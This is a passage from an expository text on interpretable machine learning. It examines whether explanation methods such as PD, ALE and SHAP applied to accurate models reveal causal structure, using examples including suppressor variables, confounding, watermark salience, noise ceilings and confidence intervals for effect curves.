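Ptolemy's system made good predictions even though it wrongly placed the Earth at the centre. Shmueli mentions that navigators used it long after astronomers had rejected it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would learn the physics behind them.

The training data were ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets moving around a star according to Newton's laws. The network was a transformer, the type used in language models, with 109 million adjustable weights. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance and were much more accurate than repeating each planet's last position.

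Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this law by training it further on a new task, predicting the force. A network that already represented the relevant quantities should have learned the task from a few examples. They gave it the true force for 1% of the observations in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

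Vafa and colleagues then repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's mass has practically no effect on its own orbit, so the positions reveal little about it. The training data therefore also included two correct force values from each test system. They used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions, and it found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. Symbolic regression found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

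Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and an arbitrary one if the predictions it has to match are poor, so the five formulas need not be five laws inside the network. The experiment does show that near-perfect prediction of orbits had not made the force easy to learn. Vafa and colleagues relate this result to the Rashomon effect, since models can produce the same outputs in different ways.

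In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, with random starting values. The network therefore had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute the distances needed to calculate the force.

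Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler simulated orbits, using the coordinates themselves as inputs. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and checked which quantities they could predict from its internal activity with a linear formula, measuring each prediction by the share of variance it explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
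|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly, as in Newton's account of the orbit. With 100 positions, it represented the size and orientation of the ellipse, as in Kepler's earlier geometric account. These results show what information the network contained, but not whether its predictions depended on it.

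The networks given more past positions also predicted more accurately, so choosing a network by its test error would favour Kepler's description over Newton's. Both descriptions are correct for a single planet orbiting a star. Liu and colleagues suspect that only Newton's, which is based on force, would still work in situations very different from the training data, but they did not test this.

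## Why an accurate model can still mislead about the process

Even a model without the small errors of the orbit networks could mislead a reader about the process. Suppose a learning algorithm returned the regression function itself, so that $\hat f = f$ for every combination of feature values. Every effect curve would then be the true effect. But $f$ gives only the average outcome among cases with given feature values. It does not show why those cases have that outcome, or what would happen if someone changed a feature.

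### A weight for an unrelated feature

Suppose an engineer wants to measure a signal $Z$. One sensor records the signal plus a background hum, $X_1 = Z + H$. A second sensor, further away, records only the hum, $X_2 = H$. The signal and the hum are independent. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives the signal exactly, so the regression function is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2.$$

The second sensor has a weight of −1, although its readings alone contain no information about the signal. It improves prediction by cancelling noise in the first sensor's readings. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. If $Z$ and $H$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 4, the first sensor alone explains 20% of the variance of the signal, the second alone explains none, and both together explain all of it.

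The next table shows the results of applying several methods to this perfect model. The SHAP values are for a case with a signal of 1 and a hum of 2, so the readings are 3 and 2.

| Method | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the PD and ALE curves | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, interventional | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, observational | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Permutation importance, free shuffling | 10 | 8 |
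| Permutation importance, new values that fit the other reading | 2 | 1.6 |
| Slope of the marginal curve | 0.2 | 0 |
| Covariance with the prediction | 1 | 0 |

Only the last two rows show that the second sensor is unrelated to the signal. Even the observational version of SHAP, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the data", gives the second sensor a share of the attribution, because its reading becomes informative about the signal once the first sensor's reading is known.

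*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general case, with an outcome of −1 or 1 and correlated noise in the two features. PD, LIME, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor, which is the irrelevant feature, a nonzero score. Its marginal curve is flat, and its covariance measure is zero. In the best model, the suppressor's weight is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of the informative feature, where $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the noise's standard deviations in the informative feature and the suppressor. If $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's in absolute value. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*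 (2021), found that many popular methods perform poorly on simulated data of this kind.

Suppressors also occur outside engineering. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to adjust each reading for the patient's age, and therefore gives age a weight.

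Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, work through a similar example with numbers. Some patients eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, against their doctor's advice. Their glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes, and 15% of patients have it. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 97% if $C = 30$, 21% if $C = 60$ and 0.2% if $C = 90$. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. SHAP therefore gives large breakfasts negative values, and a careless reader could conclude that they protect against diabetes.

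Glucose is a collider in this example, which means it has two separate causes. Two independent causes generally become associated among cases with the same value of their common effect. Martin and Haufe treat suppression and this collider bias as the same phenomenon.

### Whether the method or the reader is mistaken

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for importance scores: a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that methods that violate this requirement cannot reliably help people check models, make discoveries or find interventions. For example, a doctor who knows that age is unrelated to a disease might reject a good model because its explanation includes age. In a hiring model, a weight on an applicant's sex could be a sign of discrimination, or the model might be using sex to remove its influence from another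 feature, and the explanation does not show which. Common tests of explanations do not solve this problem, because they check whether removing an important feature lowers accuracy, and removing a suppressor does lower it.

The weight of −1 is correct. Among cases with the same first reading, the signal is lower by 1 for each additional unit of hum. This is a fact about the joint distribution of the data, and ignoring it would make predictions much worse. It is a mistake, though, to read the weight as describing how hum and signal vary together when the first reading is unknown. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends interventional SHAP on related grounds, arguing that to explain a model, one should ask how its output changes when somebody sets an input by hand, regardless of how the inputs are associated.

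This reply shows that the methods do not miscalculate, but it does not justify the common reading of their results. The review of business studies showed that researchers often present a feature's importance in a model as a fact about the data. Haufe and colleagues are right that a high score does not support even the claim that the feature and the outcome are associated.

Looking at each feature on its own would avoid the problem with suppressors but miss features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe therefore reject one-feature-at-a-time measures as incomplete. Their method, cc-Shapley, replaces the observed values of the other features with values set by intervention. An artificially set glucose level reveals nothing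 about whether a patient has diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. To compute these scores, the analyst has to know which variables cause which, and the data alone generally do not show that.

### Watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs

The explanations in the sensor example are at least faithful to the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether popular methods for explaining image classifiers even reflect what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs, in three versions of the data:

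- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue.
- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it contained no information about the animal.
- In the third version, no picture had a watermark.

The next table gives the probability, in percent, that a network scored a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

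| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that the networks trained on confounded pictures relied on the watermark, since they did much worse once it stopped being a clue. An explanation method that reflects what a network has learned should give the watermark more importance in these networks than in the others.

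Clark and colleagues applied five methods, including a version of SHAP, and divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 2 if the test picture had a watermark and about 1 if it did not. Across all networks, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

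The balanced networks may have learned to subtract the watermark from the picture underneath, and this suppression could explain some of the importance the methods gave the watermark. But the methods gave it even more importance in networks trained without watermarks, which suppression cannot explain. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous features of the test picture, such as bright areas.

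A second experiment, which retrained the networks with the coding of brightness reversed so that bright pixels had low numbers, supports this. Accuracy hardly changed, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Part of the reason is that such scores can depend directly on a pixel's value. Integrated gradients, another of the five methods, multiplies an average slope by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline, which is often black. A bright pixel can therefore get a high score even if the slope is ordinary.

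They found a similar pattern with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. The networks' score fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness was no longer a clue. But for four of the five methods, the importance they assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was.

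The study shows that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that a network depends on it, because the methods also highlight the same watermark in networks that do not. The methods may still be able to reveal a misleading clue in other conditions, since the study used one type of network and the default settings of each method. It also ignored the sign of the scores, so a watermark that counted as evidence for a dog would look the same as one that the network subtracted as noise.

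### Association and intervention

A feature strongly associated with the outcome may have no effect on it, or an effect in the opposite direction from the association. In an invented hospital with 1,000 pneumonia patients, for example, doctors give a drug mostly to severe cases.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
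| Severe cases | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups. But if the dataset does not record severity, the regression function is 33% with the drug and 18% without it, so a perfect model's PD curve would rise by 15 percentage points. The curve correctly shows that treated patients die more often. However, the death rate would be 22.5% (the average of 5% and 40%) if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 30% if they gave it to nobody.

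Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) recounts a real case in which a learning algorithm predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital's policy was to send such patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The association was real, but treating asthma as a sign of low risk would have put those patients in danger.

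Sometimes the outcome causes the feature. In another of Zhao and Hastie's examples, students who study longer get better grades, so a teacher can use grades to estimate how long each student studied. Giving a student a few extra points would not change the hours already spent studying. Suppose hours and grades are standardized and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.6. The best prediction of hours is then 0.6 times the grade. The distribution and the regression function could be exactly the same if grades determined hours, so no amount of data on these two variables alone is enough to determine which one causes the other.

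### When a PD curve describes an effect

If the hospital's dataset includes severity, the PD curve gives the right answer. Setting every patient to "given the drug" and averaging over the 500 mild and 500 severe cases yields 22.5%, and setting every patient to "not given" yields 30%. The marginal curve would still be 33% and 18%. But the marginal curve correctly showed no association between the hum and the signal, so neither curve is right for every purpose.

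Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for PD is identical to the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating the effects of interventions. With a perfect model, the PD curve of feature $j$ therefore shows the average outcome that would result from setting the feature to each value, provided that the other features meet two conditions:

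1. None of them is an effect of feature $j$, directly or indirectly.
2. Together they block every back-door path between feature $j$ and the outcome. Such a path is a chain of causal links, in any direction, that begins with a link into feature $j$. Usually it runs through a common cause, and including that cause among the features blocks it.

The hospital data violate the second condition if they omit severity. Adding too many features can easily violate the first. Suppose the drug works entirely by reducing inflammation, and the dataset also records inflammation the following day. Among patients with the same severity and next-day inflammation, the drug makes no further difference, so its PD curve is flat.

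The sensor example also violates the first condition. The hum affects the first sensor's reading, but the PD curve for the second sensor keeps that reading fixed while the hum changes. As a result, the curve has a slope of −1 even though the hum has no effect on the signal.

Zhao and Hastie say a causal reading requires a model that predicts well, enough subject knowledge to justify the two conditions, and a suitable plot, such as PD or ICE. The feature must also vary among otherwise similar cases, or the model has to extrapolate.

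Zhao and Hastie illustrated the approach by estimating the effect of air pollution on house prices in the Boston housing data. They assumed that pollution does not cause any other feature and that the other features block all back-door paths. The PD curves from three tree-based models suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal, and their first assumption is debatable. If pollution drives richer residents away, the share of poorer residents, another feature in the data, is partly an effect of pollution.

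The same data show why anyone asking a causal question needs to specify which effect they mean. House prices tend to rise with distance from Boston's employment centres, but a random forest's ICE curves fall. Zhao and Hastie suggest that the rise is the total effect, which includes consequences of location such as lower crime. The falling curves show the direct effect, with crime and the other features held fixed. All else being equal, people seem to pay more to live near the centres, mainly at very short distances.

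The way cases enter a dataset can also break the back-door conditions. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated 2,000 job seekers whose age and gender affected whether they applied for a job. In the simulation, 23% of one gender group applied and 63% of the other. Experience raised the chance of an interview, and age and gender affected both. An employer's records contain only the applicants, among whom age and gender are related differently than among all job seekers. A PD curve for experience from these records can therefore partly reflect who applied. Zhao and Hastie themselves warn that PD and ICE should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

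### Oh and Jin's argument

Oh and Jin (2026) make a more general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They argue that a reliable model, whose predictions match the outcomes, and a faithful explanation of that model do not together justify a claim about the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its "causal, mechanistic, or counterfactual organisation". A test of reliability compares predictions with outcomes, and a test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither test examines how the phenomenon works, so better results on both would still not justify such a claim. Oh and Jin support this with three cases, in which the model matches progressively more of the phenomenon.

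The first case is a 2021 study of networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources as their training data. Explanations correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. These markers differed between positive and negative images because the two sets came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

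In the second case, the misleading clue predicts the disease in all the available data. Suppose that sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones when they are X-rayed. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the position then make identical predictions for every available image, so no test on those images can distinguish them. An image of a sick patient lying in the healthy patients' position would distinguish them, but the records contain none. Someone has to take such an image deliberately, or know of a hospital that X-rays all patients in the same position. Either way, the deciding evidence comes from outside the model and its explanation.

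In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon for every possible input. Oh and Jin imagine two such models, one whose internal steps correspond to those of the phenomenon and one that reaches the same outputs by other steps. Each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist with the first model would be right about the phenomenon, but only by luck, since the same evidence would have misled a scientist with the second.

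This last case applies to explanations of a network's internal workings. It matters less for PD, ALE and SHAP, which use only a model's predictions, because two models that agree on every input have identical curves and SHAP values. But the example of hours and grades leads to the same conclusion for these methods. The regression function in that example is the same in two worlds with opposite causes, so even a perfect explanation of it is consistent with both.

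Oh and Jin accept that a scientist can avoid the problem by building known causes into the model, but they point out that the scientist then supplies the causal claim instead of learning it from the model. They also accept a more modest use of explanations, as sources of hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work. Even for this use, they think an explanation needs outside support, such as existing theory or the possibility of an experiment, because without it the explanation describes only the model as an instrument.

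### Starting from the question

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, are more optimistic. They agree that many explanation methods describe only the model, and that the individual weights of a neural network usually correspond to nothing in the world. But the model as a whole approximates the regression function, which is a property of the phenomenon. They propose five steps for learning about the phenomenon from such a model:

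1. State the scientific question as a mathematical quantity.
2. Show that the best possible predictor, together with knowledge of the distribution of the data, determines this quantity.
3. Choose a method that computes the quantity from the best predictor and gives nearly the right answer for a model that is nearly as good.
4. Estimate the result from the available data.
5. Quantify the uncertainty from both the fitted model and the limited data.

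Their example concerns students in Portugal, whose grades range from 0 to 20. A researcher wants to know how the expected grade in mathematics, $Y$, varies with the grade in Portuguese, $X_p$, so the quantity is $E[Y \mid X_p]$. She trains a neural network on all the recorded features, which include the parents' education. The network's mean squared test error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear regression on the Portuguese grade alone. Since

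$$E[Y \mid X_p] = E[f(X) \mid X_p],$$

the regression function determines the answer if one also knows how the other features are distributed among students with each Portuguese grade. The right method is therefore the marginal curve.

The researcher estimates it by averaging the network's predictions among students with the same Portuguese grade. Some grades are rare, so she adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grade raised or lowered by up to three points, reasoning that performance and marking vary by about that much. The resulting curve rises clearly between grades 8 and 17. Outside that range, the uncertainty is too large for a firm conclusion.

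The second step protects best against the errors in this section because it separates questions that readers can easily confuse when they look at a single plot. The next table applies this step to the earlier examples.

| Question | Does the regression function determine the answer? |
|---|---|
| Is the average signal different when there is more hum? | Yes, together with the distribution of the features. There is no difference. |
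| How does the best prediction change with the hum, for the same first reading? | Yes. It falls by 1 per unit. |
| What would happen to the signal if someone increased the hum? | No. It takes causal knowledge to see that nothing would happen. |
| How many patients would die if all received the drug? | Only if the features include severity and the back-door conditions hold. |

The last step of the account has a weakness. The intervals that include the model's error are valid only if the learning algorithm is unbiased. This is the demanding condition described earlier, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that nobody can test it. The next section covers these intervals.

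### Where the two accounts disagree

The two papers disagree less about causes than their conclusions suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues say that models trained only to predict generally cannot answer causal questions. The researcher in their example can learn how the two grades are associated, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's mathematics. They allow exceptions, including PD under the back-door conditions, but knowing that those conditions hold takes the kind of outside knowledge that Oh and Jin require.

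Freiesleben and colleagues disagree with Oh and Jin about what counts as learning about a phenomenon. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the distribution of outcomes given the features part of the phenomenon, so they count a well-estimated association as a scientific result. Oh and Jin exclude predictive regularities from what they call structure. They accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions, but they treat its explanation as, at best, a hypothesis about how the phenomenon works.

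Freiesleben and colleagues have the better case in the example of the Portuguese students. The claim that students with higher grades in Portuguese also tend to have higher grades in mathematics is about students, not a neural network, and it can be true whatever the cause. Oh and Jin's conclusion that reliability and faithfulness are not enough is sound, but it depends on restricting structure to causes and mechanisms. The claim about grades concerns neither, so their argument gives no reason to doubt it.

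The X-ray networks are a harder case for Freiesleben and colleagues. In the collected images, the markers really were associated with the diagnosis, so all five steps could have led to a correct statement about those images. It would be a mistake to apply that statement to COVID-19 patients in general. The five steps assume that the data are a random sample from the phenomenon of interest, and neither the model nor its explanation can confirm that, so a scientist has to find out where the images came from.

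## Checking whether an explanation can be read as a finding about the process

Only someone who knows the subject can judge where the data came from. An analyst can check much else with the data at hand, even though $f$ is unknown, so nobody can compare an effect curve with the true one. Each check detects only some errors.

### How close the model is to the regression function

A natural first check is the model's error on new cases. An analyst who tuned the model should estimate this error with nested cross-validation, as described earlier. For example, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* split each dataset at random 20 times, each time tuning the models by cross-validation on three quarters of the cases and scoring them on the remaining quarter.

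A model's error means little on its own, so it helps to compare it with the errors of simpler models. Molnar and colleagues predicted the quality scores of 1,599 wines from chemical measurements such as alcohol content and acidity. The mean squared error was 0.342 for a random forest, 0.425 for a linear regression and 0.456 for a single decision tree. The 95% interval for the forest's advantage over the regression ran from 0.069 to 0.098. With so many wines, chance errors in the regression's coefficients explain very little of this gap, so the true relationship must be nonlinear. This is a modest finding about the process, but it does not show that the forest's curve for any particular feature is right.

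If the complex model is hardly better than the simple one, the data give little support to any bends that appear only in its effect curves. If it is clearly better, the analyst still doesn't know how far it is from $f$. For squared error, Molnar and colleagues split the expected error on new cases into three parts:

$$\text{noise variance} + \text{average squared bias} + \text{average variance of the predictions}.$$

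Only the last two parts measure the distance from $f$. A model that reproduced $f$ exactly would still have the first part, so the highest share of variance that any model can explain is

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X)) + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This limit is often called the noise ceiling. In one of Molnar and colleagues' simulations, the outcome is $x_1 - x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, and both features are uniform between 0 and 1. The variance of $f$ is 1/6, so the ceiling is 1/7. A model that explained 14% of the variance there would be almost perfect. In Apley's simulation, where the ceiling was 97.2%, a model that explained 90% would still miss 7% of the variance that $f$ explains.

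The ceiling also tightens the earlier bound on partial dependence (PD) curves. If the features are independent, the typical error of a PD curve is at most $\sqrt{R^2_{\max} - R^2}$ standard deviations of the outcome. For a model with an $R^2$ of 0.90, this bound is 0.14 if the ceiling is 0.92 and 0.32 if the analyst knows nothing about the noise.

Estimating the noise requires cases with the same feature values. If two such cases have outcomes $Y$ and $Y'$, the expected value of $(Y - Y')^2$ is $2\sigma^2$, so half the average squared difference over many pairs estimates the noise variance. Exact matches are rare when there are many features. Using near matches overestimates the noise, because it includes differences in $f$ between the two cases, and so makes the model look better than it is. Measuring the same patient twice underestimates the noise and makes the model look worse than it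 is, because it captures the instrument's error but not the differences between patients who have the same recorded features.

Sometimes the form of the outcome sets a minimum for the noise. The wine scores are whole numbers, and a whole-number score that averages 5.5 must have a variance of at least 0.25. If the true averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, the minimum variance averages 1/6, or about 0.17. At least that much of the forest's error of 0.342, nearly half, would then be noise that no model could remove. The typical distance between the forest and $f$ would be at most 0.42 points, instead of the 0.58 that the error alone implies.

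The ceiling does not reveal distortions in $f$ itself, such as those from measurement noise or a missing common cause.

### Refitting the model

A single effect curve shows nothing about how much it would change with another sample. Molnar and colleagues propose measuring this by refitting the model:

1. Draw a training set from the data, either by taking 63.2% of the cases at random (subsampling) or by drawing as many cases as the data contain, with replacement (bootstrapping). Bootstrapping also leaves about 36.8% of the cases unused.
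2. Train the model on this set and draw its PD curve from the unused cases. (Heiß and colleagues found that training cases usually work about as well for this.)
3. Repeat both steps $m$ times, and average the $m$ curves.
4. At each value $v$, compute the variance $S^2(v)$ of the $m$ curves around their average.

If $\overline{\mathrm{PD}}(v)$ is the averaged curve, the 95% confidence interval at $v$ is

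$$\overline{\mathrm{PD}}(v) \pm t_{m-1}\sqrt{\left(\frac1m + c\right) S^2(v)}, \qquad c = \frac{\text{number of test cases}}{\text{number of training cases}},$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is the 97.5% quantile of the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

The term $c$ corrects for overlap between the subsamples. Any two share about 63% of their cases, so their curves differ less than curves from separate samples would. Without $c$, the interval would be the usual one for the average of $m$ independent curves, and an analyst could make it as narrow as desired by refitting more often, even though the data would contain no more information. Nadeau and Bengio proposed this correction in 2003 for estimates of prediction error. With 15 subsamples and $c = 0.58$, the interval is $\pm 1.73\,S(v)$, compared with $\pm 0.55\,S(v)$ without the correction.

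Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on two simulated processes, the linear one above and

$$x_1 - \sqrt{1 - x_2} + x_3x_4 + (x_4/10)^2,$$

again with noise of variance 1. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times with 15 refits and counted how often a 95% interval contained its target. The following results are for PD curves in the second process, with 1,000 cases.

| Model | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected |
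|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 41% | 89% | 33% | 81% |
| Random forest | 38% | 86% | 36% | 83% |
| Decision tree | 59% | 97% | 51% | 94% |

When every refit used new data, which is possible only in a simulation, the usual interval covered its target 95% of the time, as intended. With a single dataset, it covered the target only 33% to 59% of the time across both processes and two sample sizes. The correction raised this to between 80% and 98%. Intervals for permutation importance were less reliable, covering their target 21% to 68% of the time without the correction and 59% to 99% with it.

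The correction is rough because it assumes that the correlation between two refits depends only on how many cases they share. Molnar and colleagues still recommend it, with about 15 refits, because coverage got worse with more. They prefer the bootstrap when caution matters, but it can put copies of one case into both the training and the validation data during tuning, so the analyst has to keep all copies of a case in the same set. The intervals also apply to one value of the feature at a time, so a whole curve lies inside its band less often than any single point does.

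### What the interval leaves out

The target in these experiments was the average curve that the learning algorithm would produce over many samples, not the true effect. The two differ for the linear regression in the second process, where the true curve for $x_2$ rises more and more steeply but every refit gives a straight line. With unlimited data, this line would have a slope of 0.8 and would be 0.27 too low at $x_2 = 1$. The 89% coverage is measured against the straight line. As the sample grows, the interval at $x_2 = 1$ narrows around the wrong value, and eventually it almost never contains the true one.

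An interval from refits therefore accounts for model variance and estimation variance but not model bias, which all the refits share. In the simulation by Heiß and colleagues, the PD curve of the tuned XGBoost models had a variance of 0.012 and a typical bias of 0.54. Even an ideal 95% interval for that curve would extend only about 0.2 in either direction, less than half the typical bias.

When the model has the right form, the same intervals do cover the true effect. Molnar and colleagues also simulated a linear process with five independent features and fitted a linear regression, which is unbiased in that setting. The corrected intervals contained the true PD curve 95% of the time. Intervals based on the regression's own standard errors did so only 34% of the time with 200 cases, because they ignored the random variation in which cases were used to draw the curve. In a linear model, that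 variation moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, so the low coverage matters little to someone who reads only the curve's shape.

An analyst can look for bias that comes from having too few cases by comparing the average curve from half of the data with the average curve from all of it. This bias shrinks as the sample grows, so a systematic difference between the curves is a warning. Finding no difference is only weak reassurance, because bias can persist in larger samples. In the XGBoost example, most of it remained with eight times as many cases. Comparing equally accurate models of different kinds can also help, although they may share an error, as described earlier.

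For single-number summaries, such as the average effect of a treatment, statisticians can correct the bias directly. *A Simple and General Debiased Machine Learning Theorem with Finite Sample Guarantees* (Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh, 2021) studies a procedure that combines a bias correction with sample splitting, which fits the model on some cases and computes the summary on others. The paper proves that the estimate is approximately normal around the true value for any learner that meets a few conditions. The confidence interval narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for summaries of the whole population, and more slowly for local ones, such as an effect at a single feature value. The true value is still a property of the distribution of the data, so calling it a causal effect requires the same outside knowledge as before.

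### Rehearsing the analysis on simulated data

Bias is visible when $f$ is known, so an analyst can repeat the whole analysis on data from an invented process that resembles the real one. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Keep the real table of features, so that the dependence between them stays the same.
2. Choose a function $f$, and compute its true effect curve.
3. Generate outcomes by adding noise to $f$, with enough noise that the model's test error is about the same as on the real data.
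4. Run every step of the original analysis, including the tuning, and draw the effect curve.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

Heiß and colleagues estimate the bias at each value $v$ as the average of the simulated curves minus the true curve, and the total variance as the variance of the simulated curves around their average. To find out how much of that variance comes from drawing the curve rather than from training the model, the analyst draws several curves for each model, each from new cases.

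It makes sense to try more than one function. Using an $f$ that does not depend on the feature of interest shows how often the analysis produces a spurious effect, and using one with the shape seen in the real curve shows whether the analysis could have recovered that shape.

Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021) give an example of such a rehearsal in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*. They simulated 3,000 cases from a linear process with four independent features and fitted a linear regression and a boosted tree model. The next table gives the average slope of each PD curve. The last column is the bootstrap standard error of the boosted trees' slope at a single point, averaged over the curve.

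| True slope | Linear regression | Boosted trees | Standard error, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| −2 | −2.01 | −1.55 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 10.02 | 8.68 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The boosted trees got the signs and the order right but underestimated all three real effects, by 38%, 23% and 13%. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the ends of the curves, where the tree model flattens out. The average used an evenly spaced grid, so the ends counted as much as the middle, where most of the cases are. Every true slope is within 1.4 standard errors of the estimate, so nobody would have noticed a bias from the standard errors alone. An analyst who ran this test before looking at real data would know to trust the signs more than the sizes.

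Cook and colleagues also suggest using the PD curves of a machine learning model to find bends and adding those bends to a linear regression. This gives a simple model that is easier to compare with theory. They warn that the regression's usual standard errors may be too small, because the same data are used to find the bends and to estimate them.

A rehearsal on simulated data is informative only if the invented process resembles the real one in the relevant respects. Using the fitted forest as $f$ is convenient but makes the test too easy for a forest, because $f$ then changes in steps, as forests do, and lacks any effect that the fitted forest did not capture. Measurement noise and hidden common causes are also absent unless the analyst adds them.

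### Two proposals for judging explanation methods

Two papers from September 2026 propose general tests of explanation methods. Neither directly tests whether an effect curve agrees with the process, so a good score on either is easy to misread.

The synthetic framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues covers images, time series and tables. For the tables, they used three features with values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The outcome was a yes if

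$$0.5\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1) + 0.25\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2) + 0.125\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3) > 0.6.$$

They trained a neural network on about four million cases. To find a feature's correct importance in a given case, they lowered the feature by one step and recorded the change in the network's output. Because the lowered value is also on the grid, the network never has to predict for a value outside its training range.

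They then measured how closely each method's scores matched the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gradient, the slope of the network's output, scored 0.98, while SHAP scored 0.60 and LIME 0.56. The gradient did better partly because the correct scores were defined as the change over one small step, which is almost the same as a slope. SHAP compared each feature with a value of zero. At $x_1 = 1$, the sine term in $x_1$ is at its highest but its slope is zero, so the two standards can rank the features very differently.

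Miró-Nicolau and colleagues state that the test measures faithfulness to the model. They consider it valid even for inaccurate models, because the correct scores come from the model's own output. A high score on the test is a reason to trust a method's description of a model. This is a necessary step, but the test does not examine how closely the model matches the process.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tests explanations by using them to rebuild a model's predictions. For PD and ALE, it starts with the average prediction and adds the height of each feature's centred curve at the case's value of that feature. SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so the paper first averages their contributions within ranges of each feature to obtain curves. The score is the share of variance in the model's predictions on held-out cases that the rebuilt predictions explain. Across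 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, the average scores were 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for PD and 0.54 for LIME. Shuffling the heights along each curve made all four scores negative, so the scores depend on the shape of the curves.

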